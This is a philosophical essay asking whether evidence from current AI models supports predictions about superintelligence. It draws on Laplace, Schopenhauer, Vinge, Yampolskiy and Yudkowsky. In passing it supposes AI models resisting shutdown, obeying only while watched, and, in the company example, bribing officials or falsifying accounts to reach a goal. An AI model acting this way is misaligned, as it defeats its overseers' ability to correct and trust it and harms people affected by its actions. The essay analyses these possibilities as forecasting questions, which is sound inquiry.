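# Can reasoning from experience tell us about minds beyond human experience?

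## The question and the ways something can lie beyond experience

People know about minds from living among other people, keeping and studying animals and, in recent years, working with AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data and can then write, calculate and carry out tasks on a computer. Nobody has met a mind more capable than humans in every respect. Whether this experience supports any conclusion about such a mind is a question in the theory of knowledge. Philosophers and theologians asked other forms of this question about God long before anyone asked it about machines.

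Someone asks a forecaster who has spent several years testing current AI models what a system far more capable than people will do. She answers that it will do what its users ask and stop when they tell it to, because nearly all the models she has tested did. A colleague with the same test records answers that it will resist being switched off, because a handful of models tried to and a more capable one would be better at it. Both are reasoning from systems that lack the capability that prompted the question. A third person might say that neither of them has grounds for any answer.

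Here, a more capable system means an AI that outperforms the best humans at the tasks in question, and a superintelligence is one that does so in nearly every domain. Capability is what a system can do, and behaviour is what it tends to do. The forecaster and her colleague disagree about behaviour, and they could do so even if they agreed completely about capability.

In late 2026, the gap between their evidence and their subject varies by task. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026) rates it as almost equal to most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch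 AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (UA.News, 2026) describes a test of personal errands in which the top-scoring model succeeded in all three identical runs less than half the time.

### Induction, analogy and extrapolation

Induction is any inference from observed cases to a conclusion that the observations do not logically guarantee. For example, if a loaf looks like the loaves that have nourished you before, you expect it to nourish you too. Henderson (2018), in *The Problem of Induction*, takes this example from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739 that no reasoning can justify such an inference. Analogy and extrapolation are both forms of induction in this broad sense.

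An analogy is an inference that two things alike in known respects are alike in a further one. Your neighbour's terrier snaps when you touch its food bowl, so you keep your hand away from your cousin's spaniel while it eats. Such arguments vary enormously in strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes a strong example and a weak one. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two have the same form and those equations determine the stresses. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does. He did not know whether turning on an axis has anything to do with life, and more likenesses of that sort would not have helped his argument much.

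Extrapolation extends a measured pattern beyond the range of the measurements. A girl who was 110 centimetres tall at five and 140 at ten has grown six centimetres a year, and at that rate she would be 2.6 metres tall at thirty. The engineering association IEEE, in *Extrapolation*, contrasts this with interpolation, which estimates values inside the measured range, such as the girl's height at seven. Montana State University, in the classroom note *Defn: Extrapolation*, tells students not to try to predict beyond the limits of their data. That is sound advice for a class on fitting lines, but taken strictly it would forbid any forecast from a trend over time, since the future is always outside the measured range.

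### Laplace's rule of succession

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace (1814) started from a simple case to work out how strongly a run of past cases should make us expect the next one. An urn holds two balls, each of them white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. This result was certain if both balls are white and had a chance of 1/4 if only one is. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now give them probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. The chance of white on a third draw is therefore 4/5 × 1 plus 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

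Now let the urn hold any mixture, and treat every proportion of white balls between none and all as equally likely before the first draw. The steps are the same, except that one averages over infinitely many possible proportions, weighting each by how well it fits the draws so far. The result is the rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

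(s + 1) / (n + 2).

In Henderson's example, if 90 of 100 balls drawn are white, the probability that the next ball is white is 91/102, or about 0.89. If all 100 are white, the probability rises to 101/102, or about 0.99, but no finite record makes it certain.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history as five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably better for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. That person relies on knowing why the sun rises, and the count of past mornings is a minor part of their evidence.

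The rule depends on the assumption that past and future cases are alike in the relevant way. Statisticians call the exact version of this assumption exchangeability. It means that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability, so white then black is as likely as black then white, and the same holds if one shuffles future draws in among past ones. The assumption fails if someone changes the coin at every throw, and Laplace wrote that the past then sheds no light on the future and it would be absurd to take account of it. A forecaster cannot avoid the problem by assuming nothing. Henderson explains that if one gives equal weight to every logically possible sequence of future events, any method of learning from the past has an expected error rate of one half, the same as tossing a coin.

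Laplace's book also describes a case where a perfect record misled a very good mathematician. Pierre de Fermat noticed that 2² + 1, 2⁴ + 1, 2⁸ + 1 and 2¹⁶ + 1 (that is, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are all prime, and he took the pattern to be general, though he admitted that he had no proof. After four successes in four trials, the rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6 that the next number is prime. Leonhard Euler found that the next number, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641. These numbers come in a fixed order, and each is roughly the square of the one before, while primes become rarer among larger numbers, so the early cases were a poor guide to the later ones. A series of AI models, each more capable than the last, seems closer to Fermat's numbers than to draws from an urn, and a forecaster who only counts how many past models behaved well leaves out the increase in capability.

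### Five ways of lying beyond experience

"Beyond experience" can mean at least five things, and arguments about AI often slide between them:

- not yet observed, but of a familiar kind (tomorrow's sunrise);
- outside the measured range (a bridge longer than any built so far);
- of a kind never observed (the first nuclear reactor, before it ran);
- observable, but too complex for us to understand (a proof no human can follow);
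- beyond all possible experience (a creator outside time).

Tomorrow's sunrise is beyond experience only because it has not happened yet. Counting works well here, and knowing the mechanism works better.

The long bridge uses familiar steel and cables in familiar wind, but its span is longer than any built before. The danger is that an effect too small to matter at short spans comes to dominate at long ones. A cable's weight grows with its length while the strength of the steel stays the same, so at some span the cable can barely hold itself up. A forecaster who knew only that every longer bridge so far had stood would not foresee this limit. Engineers can calculate it before anyone builds the bridge because they know what kept the earlier bridges standing.

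Before December 1942 nobody had watched a nuclear reactor run, so the record of past reactors was empty. For an empty record (s and n both zero), the rule of succession gives 1/2, whatever the question. Applied to a wholly new kind of AI, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the system will be obedient, 1/2 that it will be hostile and 1/2 that it will be indifferent. These probabilities add up to 1.5, even though at most one of the outcomes can be true. Counting past cases is useless here, but a new kind of thing can consist of familiar kinds of parts. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago had measured how uranium nuclei split and how many neutrons they release, and they used those measurements to calculate how the whole reactor would behave.

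Without that sort of knowledge, we can conclude little about what something is like, even if we can infer that it probably exists. Laplace judged by analogy with the Earth that the sun probably gives rise to life on Jupiter too. But he refused to infer that living things there resemble those on Earth, and thought that even the most active imagination could form no idea of how they are built.

A proof that no human can follow raises a different difficulty, since nothing about it is hidden. Suppose a computer produces ten million lines of argument and a second program checks each line. Anyone can read any page, but nobody can hold enough of the proof in mind to see why the theorem is true, or to guess halfway through where the argument is going. Without understanding the proofs, people could still learn a good deal about the machine, such as how often its proofs pass the check and on which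 subjects it fails. It is less clear whether that record would warn anyone of a failure unlike the earlier ones.

A creator outside time is out of reach in a much stronger sense, because no instrument and no amount of waiting would let anyone encounter it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant and his successor Arthur Schopenhauer called such things transcendent, meaning that they lie beyond all possible experience. Possible experience is everything that beings with our kind of mind could in principle encounter in space and time, whether or not anyone has yet. Whatever falls within it is immanent, including the sunrise, the bridge, the reactor and the proof, however surprising they may turn out to be. Schopenhauer argued that no inference from experience reaches the transcendent. On his view, if a superintelligence were transcendent, the forecaster and her colleague could infer nothing about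 it from their records.

### Where a more capable AI belongs

There is some case for putting future AI in each of the four immanent places. The next model from a company that builds all its models in much the same way looks like one more case of a familiar kind. If a score has risen steadily from model to model, a more capable system looks like a longer bridge, with more of something we already measure. But a bridge has a length in metres, and it is not clear that AI has anything comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses the objection that abilities emerge so unevenly across domains that there is no single dimension to track. It points out that a system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to general human-level ability or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

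Other considerations make the case look more like the reactor. Sarma and colleagues describe the arrival of artificial general intelligence (systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level) as a one-time event that has not occurred. Nobody can yet score forecasters on predicting it, and a good record on short, well-defined questions about AI may not carry over to it. A system could also resemble the unfollowable proof, whatever else is true of it, if people could record everything it does and still not see why it does it.

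How far a claim about an AI system lies beyond experience may depend more on the claim than on the system. How many programming tasks next year's model will complete is close to a familiar kind of question. Whether a system would still stop when told to, once nobody could force it to, concerns a situation that today's models have not been in. There may be no record of it to reason from, just as there was none for nuclear reactors in 1941. The same system can raise both questions, which is part of why people looking at the same evidence misunderstand each other.

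The last possibility is that a superintelligence is transcendent. This seems the least likely of the five, since a data centre occupies a particular place and produces its outputs at particular times. But Schopenhauer's argument concerned what can be known of a mind as well as where it is, and it is less obvious that a mind's workings must lie within possible experience just because its hardware does.

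## Schopenhauer on inference beyond all possible experience

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) took the core of his argument from Kant and used it against philosophers and theologians who claimed to prove things about God, the soul and the origin of the world. The fullest version is in *The World as Will and Idea* (English edition 1909), which he first published at the end of 1818 and greatly expanded in 1844. He thought we can learn nothing from experience about what lies beyond it. People sometimes reduce his argument to this claim, but he also thought we can learn far more from experience than Kant allowed, and it is not obvious that he could consistently hold both views.

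### Kant's three assumptions

Metaphysics, as Kant's predecessors practised it, tried to establish by reasoning alone what the world ultimately is and why it exists. Schopenhauer lists three assumptions that Kant shared with them:

1. Metaphysics is the science of what lies beyond the possibility of all experience.
2. Principles drawn from experience cannot take us there. Only what we know independently of experience could reach further than possible experience.
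3. Human reason does contain some knowledge of this kind.

Philosophers call such knowledge a priori. The most important example here is the principle that every change has a cause. If a kettle boiled on a cold stove, you would look for the cause, and it would not occur to you that there might be none. Kant and his predecessors agreed that people bring this conviction to experience rather than learn it from experience, but they explained it differently. His predecessors thought such principles were eternal truths that hold for everything that exists, while Kant thought they were forms of the human intellect, the ways our minds have to arrange whatever reaches them. He said the same of space and time.

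Someone with a black-and-white camera knows before taking a picture that it will contain no red. She can be certain because this is a fact about the camera, and for the same reason she can't learn anything from it about her subject's colours. Kant thought that our a priori knowledge is like this. We can be sure that every change we meet will have a cause, because our minds arrange all changes that way, but this gives us no grounds for applying the principle to anything our minds do not arrange. He used the term "thing in itself" for what something is apart from how it appears to a knowing mind. He concluded that we cannot know the thing in itself, and that metaphysics in the sense of the first assumption is impossible.

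### From the given to the not given

Schopenhauer thought that Kant had won this argument completely. He describes the older metaphysics as an attempt to reason from the given to the not given, much as one works out a triangle from two sides and an angle. A detective who infers a boot from a bootprint does something similar. Each inference relies on a law that connects the given with the not given. Theologians who inferred a creator from the world relied on the law of causality.

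So inferring something beyond all possible experience requires a law that reaches that far, and the law must either come from experience, like the law of gravitation, or be a priori, like the law of causality. In *On the Fourfold Root of the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (English edition 1907), Schopenhauer points out that induction never makes a law drawn from experience more than approximately certain. Astronomers of his day still watched for signs that gravitation might fail outside the solar system. An a priori law is certain, but it only connects one possible experience with another, so we cannot use it to infer something that no experience could contain.

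This leaves room for inferences that go far beyond what is already known. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the spot. Nobody had recognised Neptune as a planet before, but it was always part of possible experience, because anyone with a good enough telescope could have done so.

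### The hired cab

The *Fourfold Root*, which began as Schopenhauer's doctoral thesis of 1813, also contains a separate argument about what the law of causality covers. He states that whenever something enters a new state, there must have been an earlier state that the new one regularly follows. Suppose a piece of wood catches fire. It had to be combustible, in contact with oxygen and hot enough. The heat came from sunlight through a burning-glass, after a cloud moved away. Wind moved the cloud, uneven air density produced the wind, and so on without end. Every link in the chain is a change. He thinks it is a mistake to call the burning-glass the cause, since it may have lain there all day without setting fire to anything.

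The traditional argument for a first cause follows such a chain back from its near end. Every event has a cause, which has its own cause, so something must have started it all, namely God. Schopenhauer complains that people who argue this way treat the law of causality like a hired cab, which they send away when they reach their destination. He thinks it is more like the broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water because the apprentice cannot stop it. If every cause is a change, a first cause would also be a change, and would need an earlier change to cause it.

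Schopenhauer also considers whether a first state of matter could have started the chain of causes. If that state was enough to produce what came next, then what came next would also have existed from eternity, and the present could not have only just arrived. If the state began to act at a particular moment, something must have changed to make it act, and that change needs a cause.

This argument does not depend on Kant's theory of the mind. Anyone who accepts the law that every change follows from an earlier change contradicts themselves if they conclude that one change did not. But a theologian can reject the law in that form. The philosopher Thomas Brown defined a cause as an object or substance that comes before the change, and an unchanging God could be a cause in that sense. Schopenhauer accuses Brown of choosing this definition to leave room for God, which may be true but does not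 show that the definition is wrong. His better reply is that an object that was there all along does not explain why the change happened when it did.

### Empty concepts and the plane without volume

Schopenhauer thinks that reasoning from the meaning of words such as "infinite", "absolute" or "perfect", instead of from laws, cannot take us beyond experience, because concepts contain no more than the perceptions from which people drew them. You get the concept of a dog by ignoring the differences among the dogs you have met, so analysing the concept can only give you back some of what you perceived in them. His best example is "perfect", which means that something fully matches a concept one already has, as a perfect circle matches the concept of a circle. Without such a concept, he thinks, talk of a "most perfect being" is a jingle of words.

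He makes an exception for mathematics. A mathematician can work with bare symbols and reach a result that is certain, even though nobody could have seen it by looking. Schopenhauer thinks this is possible because mathematical concepts come from our a priori grasp of space and quantity, so we can always check a step by calculating or drawing the figure, whereas we cannot check reasoning about the absolute this way.

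Schopenhauer says that more experience would bring us no closer to the thing in itself, even if physics advanced indefinitely and we could travel to every planet and every fixed star. Similarly, extending a plane increases its area but never gives it volume. In bridge building, by contrast, engineers learn something from each longer span about the next.

The comparison does not prove much by itself, because we can sometimes learn about volume from flat data. A hospital scanner takes flat X-ray images from many angles and builds a solid picture of the patient's body from them. It can do this because engineers know how the images depend on the body. Schopenhauer would reply that we know no law relating appearances to the thing in itself. He may be right, but then his conclusion depends on the earlier argument about laws, and someone who rejects that argument has no reason to be persuaded by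 the comparison with the plane.

### Reading experience like an unknown script

Schopenhauer nevertheless keeps metaphysics, and he accuses Kant of begging the question. The second assumption rules out experience as a source of metaphysics, and Schopenhauer says that Kant's only reason for it was the etymology of the word, which suggests something beyond physics. In his view, nobody had shown that the answer to the riddle of the world lies outside the world. He therefore wants metaphysics to explain experience as a whole instead, from within and by drawing on experience. He places himself midway between the omniscience that earlier philosophers claimed and Kant's despair.

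His model is deciphering a document in an unknown alphabet. One guesses what the letters stand for until they form words and connected sentences. Once the whole document makes sense, he says, no doubt remains, because such agreement could not be an accident. A wrong reading may fit some passages, but it will clash all the more with others. He thinks Leibniz's optimism, for example, clashes with the obvious misery of existence.

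Schopenhauer bases his own reading on what people know about themselves. When you raise your arm, you see it go up, as anyone else in the room does, but you also know the movement from inside, as something you are doing. We have only the outside view of everything else. He compares the inside view to an underground passage into a fortress that nobody could take by assault. Through it we find wanting and striving, which he calls will, and he concludes that the inner nature of everything, including plants and falling stones, is will. He extends it this far because he thinks human beings differ from the rest of nature only in degree, and that we should not assume a difference in kind.

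Schopenhauer admits that a metaphysics of this sort cannot have the certainty of mathematics. In *Epiphilosophy* (translated 2018), the closing chapter of the expanded work, he also says that this metaphysics reaches no conclusions about anything that might exist beyond all possible experience. He leaves open where the will came from and why it appears as a world. He compares our intellect's relation to such questions to our senses' relation to properties of bodies for which we have no sense organ.

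### Does the argument need the mind to supply the laws?

The claim that no inference can go beyond possible experience depends heavily on Kant's explanation of a priori knowledge. Räsänen (2005), in *Schopenhauer and Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, describes how Schopenhauer supports it. He argues that we know space, time and causality before any experience, so they must already lie within us. We cannot, for instance, imagine a change with no cause. Schopenhauer offers no further proof. He thinks asking for one is circular, since anyone who asks for a reason already assumes that things have reasons.

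Nussbaum, in *Schopenhauer's Rejection of Kant's Analysis of Cause and Effect*, finds this inadequate. Kant had argued, roughly, that without causality we could not distinguish the order in which things happen from the order in which we notice them. If you look at the roof of a house and then at its door, for example, you do not think the door came into being after the roof. Schopenhauer rejected the theory this argument belonged to, which in Nussbaum's view left him with a bare assertion of the kind Kant had criticised in others.

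Nussbaum also sees a circle in Schopenhauer's habit of describing the intellect as a function of the brain. The brain is part of the world of appearance, so a part of that world seems to produce the forms that make the whole of it possible. Räsänen replies that Schopenhauer describes the same forms twice, once from the knower's point of view and once as a scientist would. He finds Schopenhauer's wording confusing but not inconsistent in principle.

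Even if the mind supplies the law of causality, it does not follow that the law fails for things in themselves. Black-and-white film makes everything look black and white, but a zebra photographed with it really is black and white. So the argument can show that we have no grounds for extending causality to things in themselves, but not that doing so would give a false result.

The other difficulty is that Schopenhauer's a priori certainties have not all lasted. He held that matter can neither begin nor cease to exist, and that we know this with complete certainty before any experiment. Physicists have since seen an electron and its antiparticle meet and vanish, leaving only radiation. One could reply that energy is what lasts, but physicists needed experiments to learn that. Also, in the standard form of quantum theory, no earlier change determines when a radioactive atom will decay. So even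 within the world of experience, people's inability to imagine something seems to be poor evidence that it cannot happen.

Without the claim about the mind, a weaker argument remains: we have tested our laws only within experience, so we have no grounds for using them outside it. This is close to Hume's argument, and it rules out more than Schopenhauer wanted, because it applies equally to tomorrow's sunrise and to particles too small to see. He wanted a sharp line between what nobody has experienced yet and what nobody could ever experience. I see no reason to draw the line exactly there apart from the claim about the mind.

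### Does he break his own rule?

Schopenhauer says that the thing in itself is will, which is odd if nobody can know the thing in itself. This is one of the main complaints about his metaphysics, and *The Ambiguity in Schopenhauer's Doctrine of the Thing-in-Itself* (Özen, 2020) describes the general attitude to that metaphysics as fiercely critical.

Räsänen follows the philosopher Christopher Janaway in separating a strong version of the claim from a weaker one. In some passages Schopenhauer writes that when a person is aware of their own will, the knower and the known are the same, so the person has direct access to the thing in itself. This plainly breaks the rule, and it looks much like the direct intuition of ultimate reality that he ridiculed in Fichte and Schelling.

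Elsewhere Schopenhauer makes a more cautious claim. On this view, inner awareness is free of space and causality, but it still takes place in time and involves a knower and something known. I learn about my will one act at a time and never see it whole. The thing in itself is less hidden here than anywhere else, but we still know it only as it appears, and nobody can say what the will is apart from all appearance. Räsänen thinks this is Schopenhauer's considered view.

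Räsänen reports that Janaway also objects to the weaker version, because nothing guarantees that fewer veils bring us nearer to what is behind them. Inner awareness might simply be a different kind of awareness. Räsänen partly defends Schopenhauer, since each of us surely does understand our own actions better than a bystander can. But that concerns one person, or at most people in general, while Schopenhauer draws a conclusion about everything there is from the only case he has examined from the inside, his own. If we take away everything human from wanting, so that a stone can have it too, it is hard to say what is left.

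His defenders answer that he never meant to look behind appearances. *What Is Will?* describes John Atwell's view that will is the thing in itself "in appearance", meaning the essence of what appears rather than a reality without any conditions. Janaway's own, similar solution is to read the metaphysics of will as immanent, as an account of how experience fits together. On this reading Schopenhauer keeps his rule, but he can no longer claim to have found out what the world is apart from us, and many readers would have thought that finding this out was the point of the book.

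### Could two decipherments both work?

Suppose a scrap of cipher contains only the letters XQQZ, each standing for some other letter. It could read "book", "feel" or "moon". Schopenhauer has in mind a case more like a whole page in the same cipher, which would rule out nearly every wrong reading. But this works only if the key stays fixed. If the key can change from letter to letter, a page can be read as any other page of the same length, so the fact that a reading makes sense is no evidence that it is correct.

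Philosophers can also adjust their interpretations to fit experience. Leibniz accounted for misery by holding that even the best possible world has to contain some. Schopenhauer would call this an evasion, but an optimist might say the same of his own explanation of happiness as a brief pause in suffering. Both philosophers can make their interpretations fit all of experience, and Schopenhauer gives no rule for how much adjustment is too much.

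Decipherers can also check their work against new texts. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, in 1952. The archaeologist Carl Blegen then tried Ventris's sound values on a newly excavated tablet that had played no part in the work. The signs spelled out words for tripods and for vessels with three handles, four handles or none, next to drawings of those objects. Schopenhauer's reading can never pass such a test, because his text is experience as a whole, which he says will never change its character. He counts this as a strength, since new discoveries cannot overturn his system, but they cannot confirm it either.

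### Does the ban cover machines?

Schopenhauer never considered thinking machines, but his strict ban on inference beyond all possible experience would not apply to them. He restricts the law of causality to changes in the states of material things, and the processes inside a computer are such changes. The same would be true of a far more capable computer, because it would still be made of material parts.

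Its mind, like its hardware, may be within possible experience. Schopenhauer thought that a physical explanation of thinking must be possible in principle, just as it is for the flight of a bullet. In the *Fourfold Root* he distinguishes causes that push lifeless things, stimuli that act on plants, and motives that move animals and people through what they know. "A stone needs an impact, while man obeys a look", but both move with the same necessity. He adds that this necessity is easier to see in animals, because they respond only to what is in front of them, while people also consider things that are absent. A more capable mind might consider far more absent things, which would make it harder to predict but would not put it beyond possible experience.

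In Schopenhauer's view, we still could not know from outside what a superintelligence is in itself. But he says the same of every rock crystal, so on his principles a superintelligence is no more transcendent than a crystal, and we can still measure how a crystal bends light.

The forecaster and her colleague, who read the same test records in opposite ways, can therefore go on arguing. Each of them needs a law, learned from experience like the law of gravitation, that connects the models they have tested with a far more capable one. There is no guarantee that such a law holds so far beyond the tested models. That is a serious weakness, but more evidence can reduce it. Suppose one of them thinks the models obeyed because they were built to, and the other thinks they obeyed because someone was watching. Both readings may fit every record so far. But they are better off than Schopenhauer was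 with his decipherment, because each new model can test their readings as a new tablet would test a decipherment, provided that they write down beforehand what they expect from it.

Schopenhauer's complaint about empty concepts does apply to AI. A more capable system will, by definition, outperform people, but we can't infer from that definition what it will try to do. One person may argue that a truly superior mind would see that cruelty is wrong, and another that it would not let pity get in its way. Each has assumed the mind's character in calling it "superior" and then presented that character as a conclusion. Like "perfect", the word "superior" is incomplete until we specify what the mind is superior at. Schopenhauer's exception for mathematics also applies here. A theorem about agents could have consequences that nobody put in on purpose, though someone would still have to show that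 a real machine meets its assumptions.

Schopenhauer's comparison with the hired cab applies here too. Suppose someone argues that a superintelligence will have goals because every capable agent we know of has them. He then says that it will make no mistakes, and that the mistakes of every agent we know of are irrelevant because a superintelligence is so different. He may have a good reason to keep one generalisation and drop the other, but he has to give it.

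Schopenhauer also says that if a higher being took every trouble to explain the ultimate solution of the world's riddle to us, we would understand nothing of what it said. We grasp everything as existing side by side, one after another, or as cause and effect, and he holds that these forms apply only to appearances. His remark therefore applies to a superintelligence only when it tries to explain the ultimate nature of things. He also thought it probable that no mind of any kind could know this, in which case a superintelligence would have no such knowledge to share.

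A machine could still baffle us simply because its explanations were as hard to hold in mind as the ten-million-line proof. Notes, simpler summaries and other machines might help us follow them, but on Schopenhauer's view nothing could help us grasp the ultimate nature of things.

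## The view that a more capable mind cannot be foreseen

The forecaster and her colleague each expect something definite from a far more capable AI. Some people would tell them both to stop guessing. They think we cannot foresee what the system will do because it is so much more capable than we are, and that more evidence from lesser minds would not help.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came to this view through a failed story. He had written about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence, and the obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI, quotes his account of trying something similar. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can spend a month planning a case that a detective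 solves in a minute, but cannot give the detective an idea that the novelist is unable to have.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993) generalized this problem in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that once people create minds more intelligent than their own, those minds will drive further progress, including the creation of even more intelligent minds. He called this the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers who tried to be realistic had noticed it first. They felt "an opaque wall across the future" because even their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they could not know.

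Some people prefer to call the wall a horizon. In an email discussion of his idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge argued against this because people had adapted to whatever lay beyond earlier technological horizons, whereas he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly imagines a human mind that runs much faster, which he called weak superhumanity. We can say a fair amount about such a mind, since it would do in an afternoon what we could do in a century. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog whose mind ran enormously faster, and doubted that it would reach any human insight even after thinking for a thousand years. If he was right, imagining ourselves with more time tells us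 little about a strongly superhuman mind.

But Vinge still made some guesses about what lay beyond the wall. In the same essay he guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that they could copy and merge parts of themselves. By 1998 he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. The economist Robin Hanson complained in the email discussion that this seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. That is a little unfair, because a loss of understanding is more specific than a big change. But understanding can decline by degrees, and a partial decline would still allow some forecasts. Vinge's support for the claim was also a comparison with the past. Asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he wrote that he could offer only analogies, namely the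 rise of humankind among the animals.

The programmer Hal Finney used a similar analogy to reach a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote in the 1998 discussion that if we will be to superhuman minds as insects are to us, we should look at how insects manage. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it flees from large animals, which helps it escape a child with a net. Cockroaches and lice have thrived in human society. In the same way, we might get some simple predictions right about minds whose thoughts we could never follow. But butterflies flee large animals because natural selection eliminated those that did not over millions of years, and we have no such history with superhuman minds. Fleeing large animals also doesn't protect butterflies from other human threats, such as insecticide.

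### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that one can prove a version of Vinge's claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
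2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

Chess makes this view plausible. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself.

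The proof works only if we suppose that someone can predict all of the decisions. Someone who could predict 99 of every 100 of Deep Blue's moves would still be a weaker player, so the definition of superintelligence does not rule such a person out. The proof therefore shows only that we will fail to predict some decisions. This could matter a great deal, since one move can decide a game, but we might still predict most of them. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that his result does not exclude statistical predictions that are better than chance. He concludes that we can never have perfectly safe AI but can still have safer AI.

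It is also doubtful that making the same decisions as another mind implies being equally intelligent. A patient who has taken the same tablets for ten years can predict her doctor's next prescription without being able to practise medicine. She relies on the doctor's past prescriptions, and could not predict the treatment for a new illness. Another way to predict a program is to carry out its calculations. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes a more careful claim than Yampolskiy's, limiting it to prediction without a machine's help and to subjects too complicated for perfect play. A reader's comment below the article adds that one could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This would be impractical, because Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, and a person who managed one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A second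 computer could do it, but running that computer would not make someone a great chess player.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever produce a particular output. We can still prove things about individual programs. A program that only prints "yes" will clearly never print "no", and programmers have proved useful things about much longer programs. But the theorem does mean that nobody can count on finding such a proof for whatever program a company builds.

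### Foreseeing the outcome without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, distinguishes predicting an agent's actions from predicting their outcome, a distinction that Yampolskiy's proof does not make. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict at any junction whether she will turn left or right, but you can predict before you get into the car that the journey will end at the airport, because you know both that she wants to get you there and that she is a good enough driver to do it.

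A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that there is nothing mysterious about predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that produce it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room next Tuesday but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature stays the same because the thermostat turns the heating on or off as these conditions change.

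In chess, one can put a number on such predictions. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 91 points, perhaps from 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. Someone who barely knows the rules can do this calculation without being able to name a single move. With a lead of 800 points the expected score rises to 0.99. So as the gap between the players grows, the weaker player becomes worse at guessing the stronger one's moves, while everyone becomes surer of the result.

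A thought experiment on Arbital argues that a belief about the result of a chess game need not come from beliefs about the moves. At each turn, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is. An imaginary program called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is always the same for both programs, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably good for a reason you missed if Deep Blue does.

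### When the outcome is uncertain too

The airport prediction depends on knowing what the driver wants. If your friend secretly wanted you to miss your flight, her skill would make you more likely to miss it. Similarly, we could be sure that an AI far more capable than people would get what it wanted and still have no idea what that would be. Whether capable agents tend to seek some of the same things, whatever else they want, is a separate question. Without an answer to it or other evidence about the AI's goals, we can predict little about what will happen to us from its ability alone.

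Chess also has fixed rules about what counts as winning, so any spectator can check whether Kasparov has won. But a very capable AI told to make a company successful might design better products, bribe officials or falsify the accounts, and the owners would not regard all of these as success. There is also no complete list of the moves it could make, as there is in chess. A tenth-century commander could have guessed that an army from a thousand years later would take his castle, but he would not have thought to watch for aircraft, so his correct prediction would have been of very little use in planning a defence.

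Sometimes greater ability does not determine the outcome. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the average weather for the time of year. Better measurements help little. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. No measurement is perfect, so this limits even a mind with unlimited computing power. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. They acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is. A limit on prediction is also not always a limit on control, since a mind that cannot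 predict rain can still build a roof.

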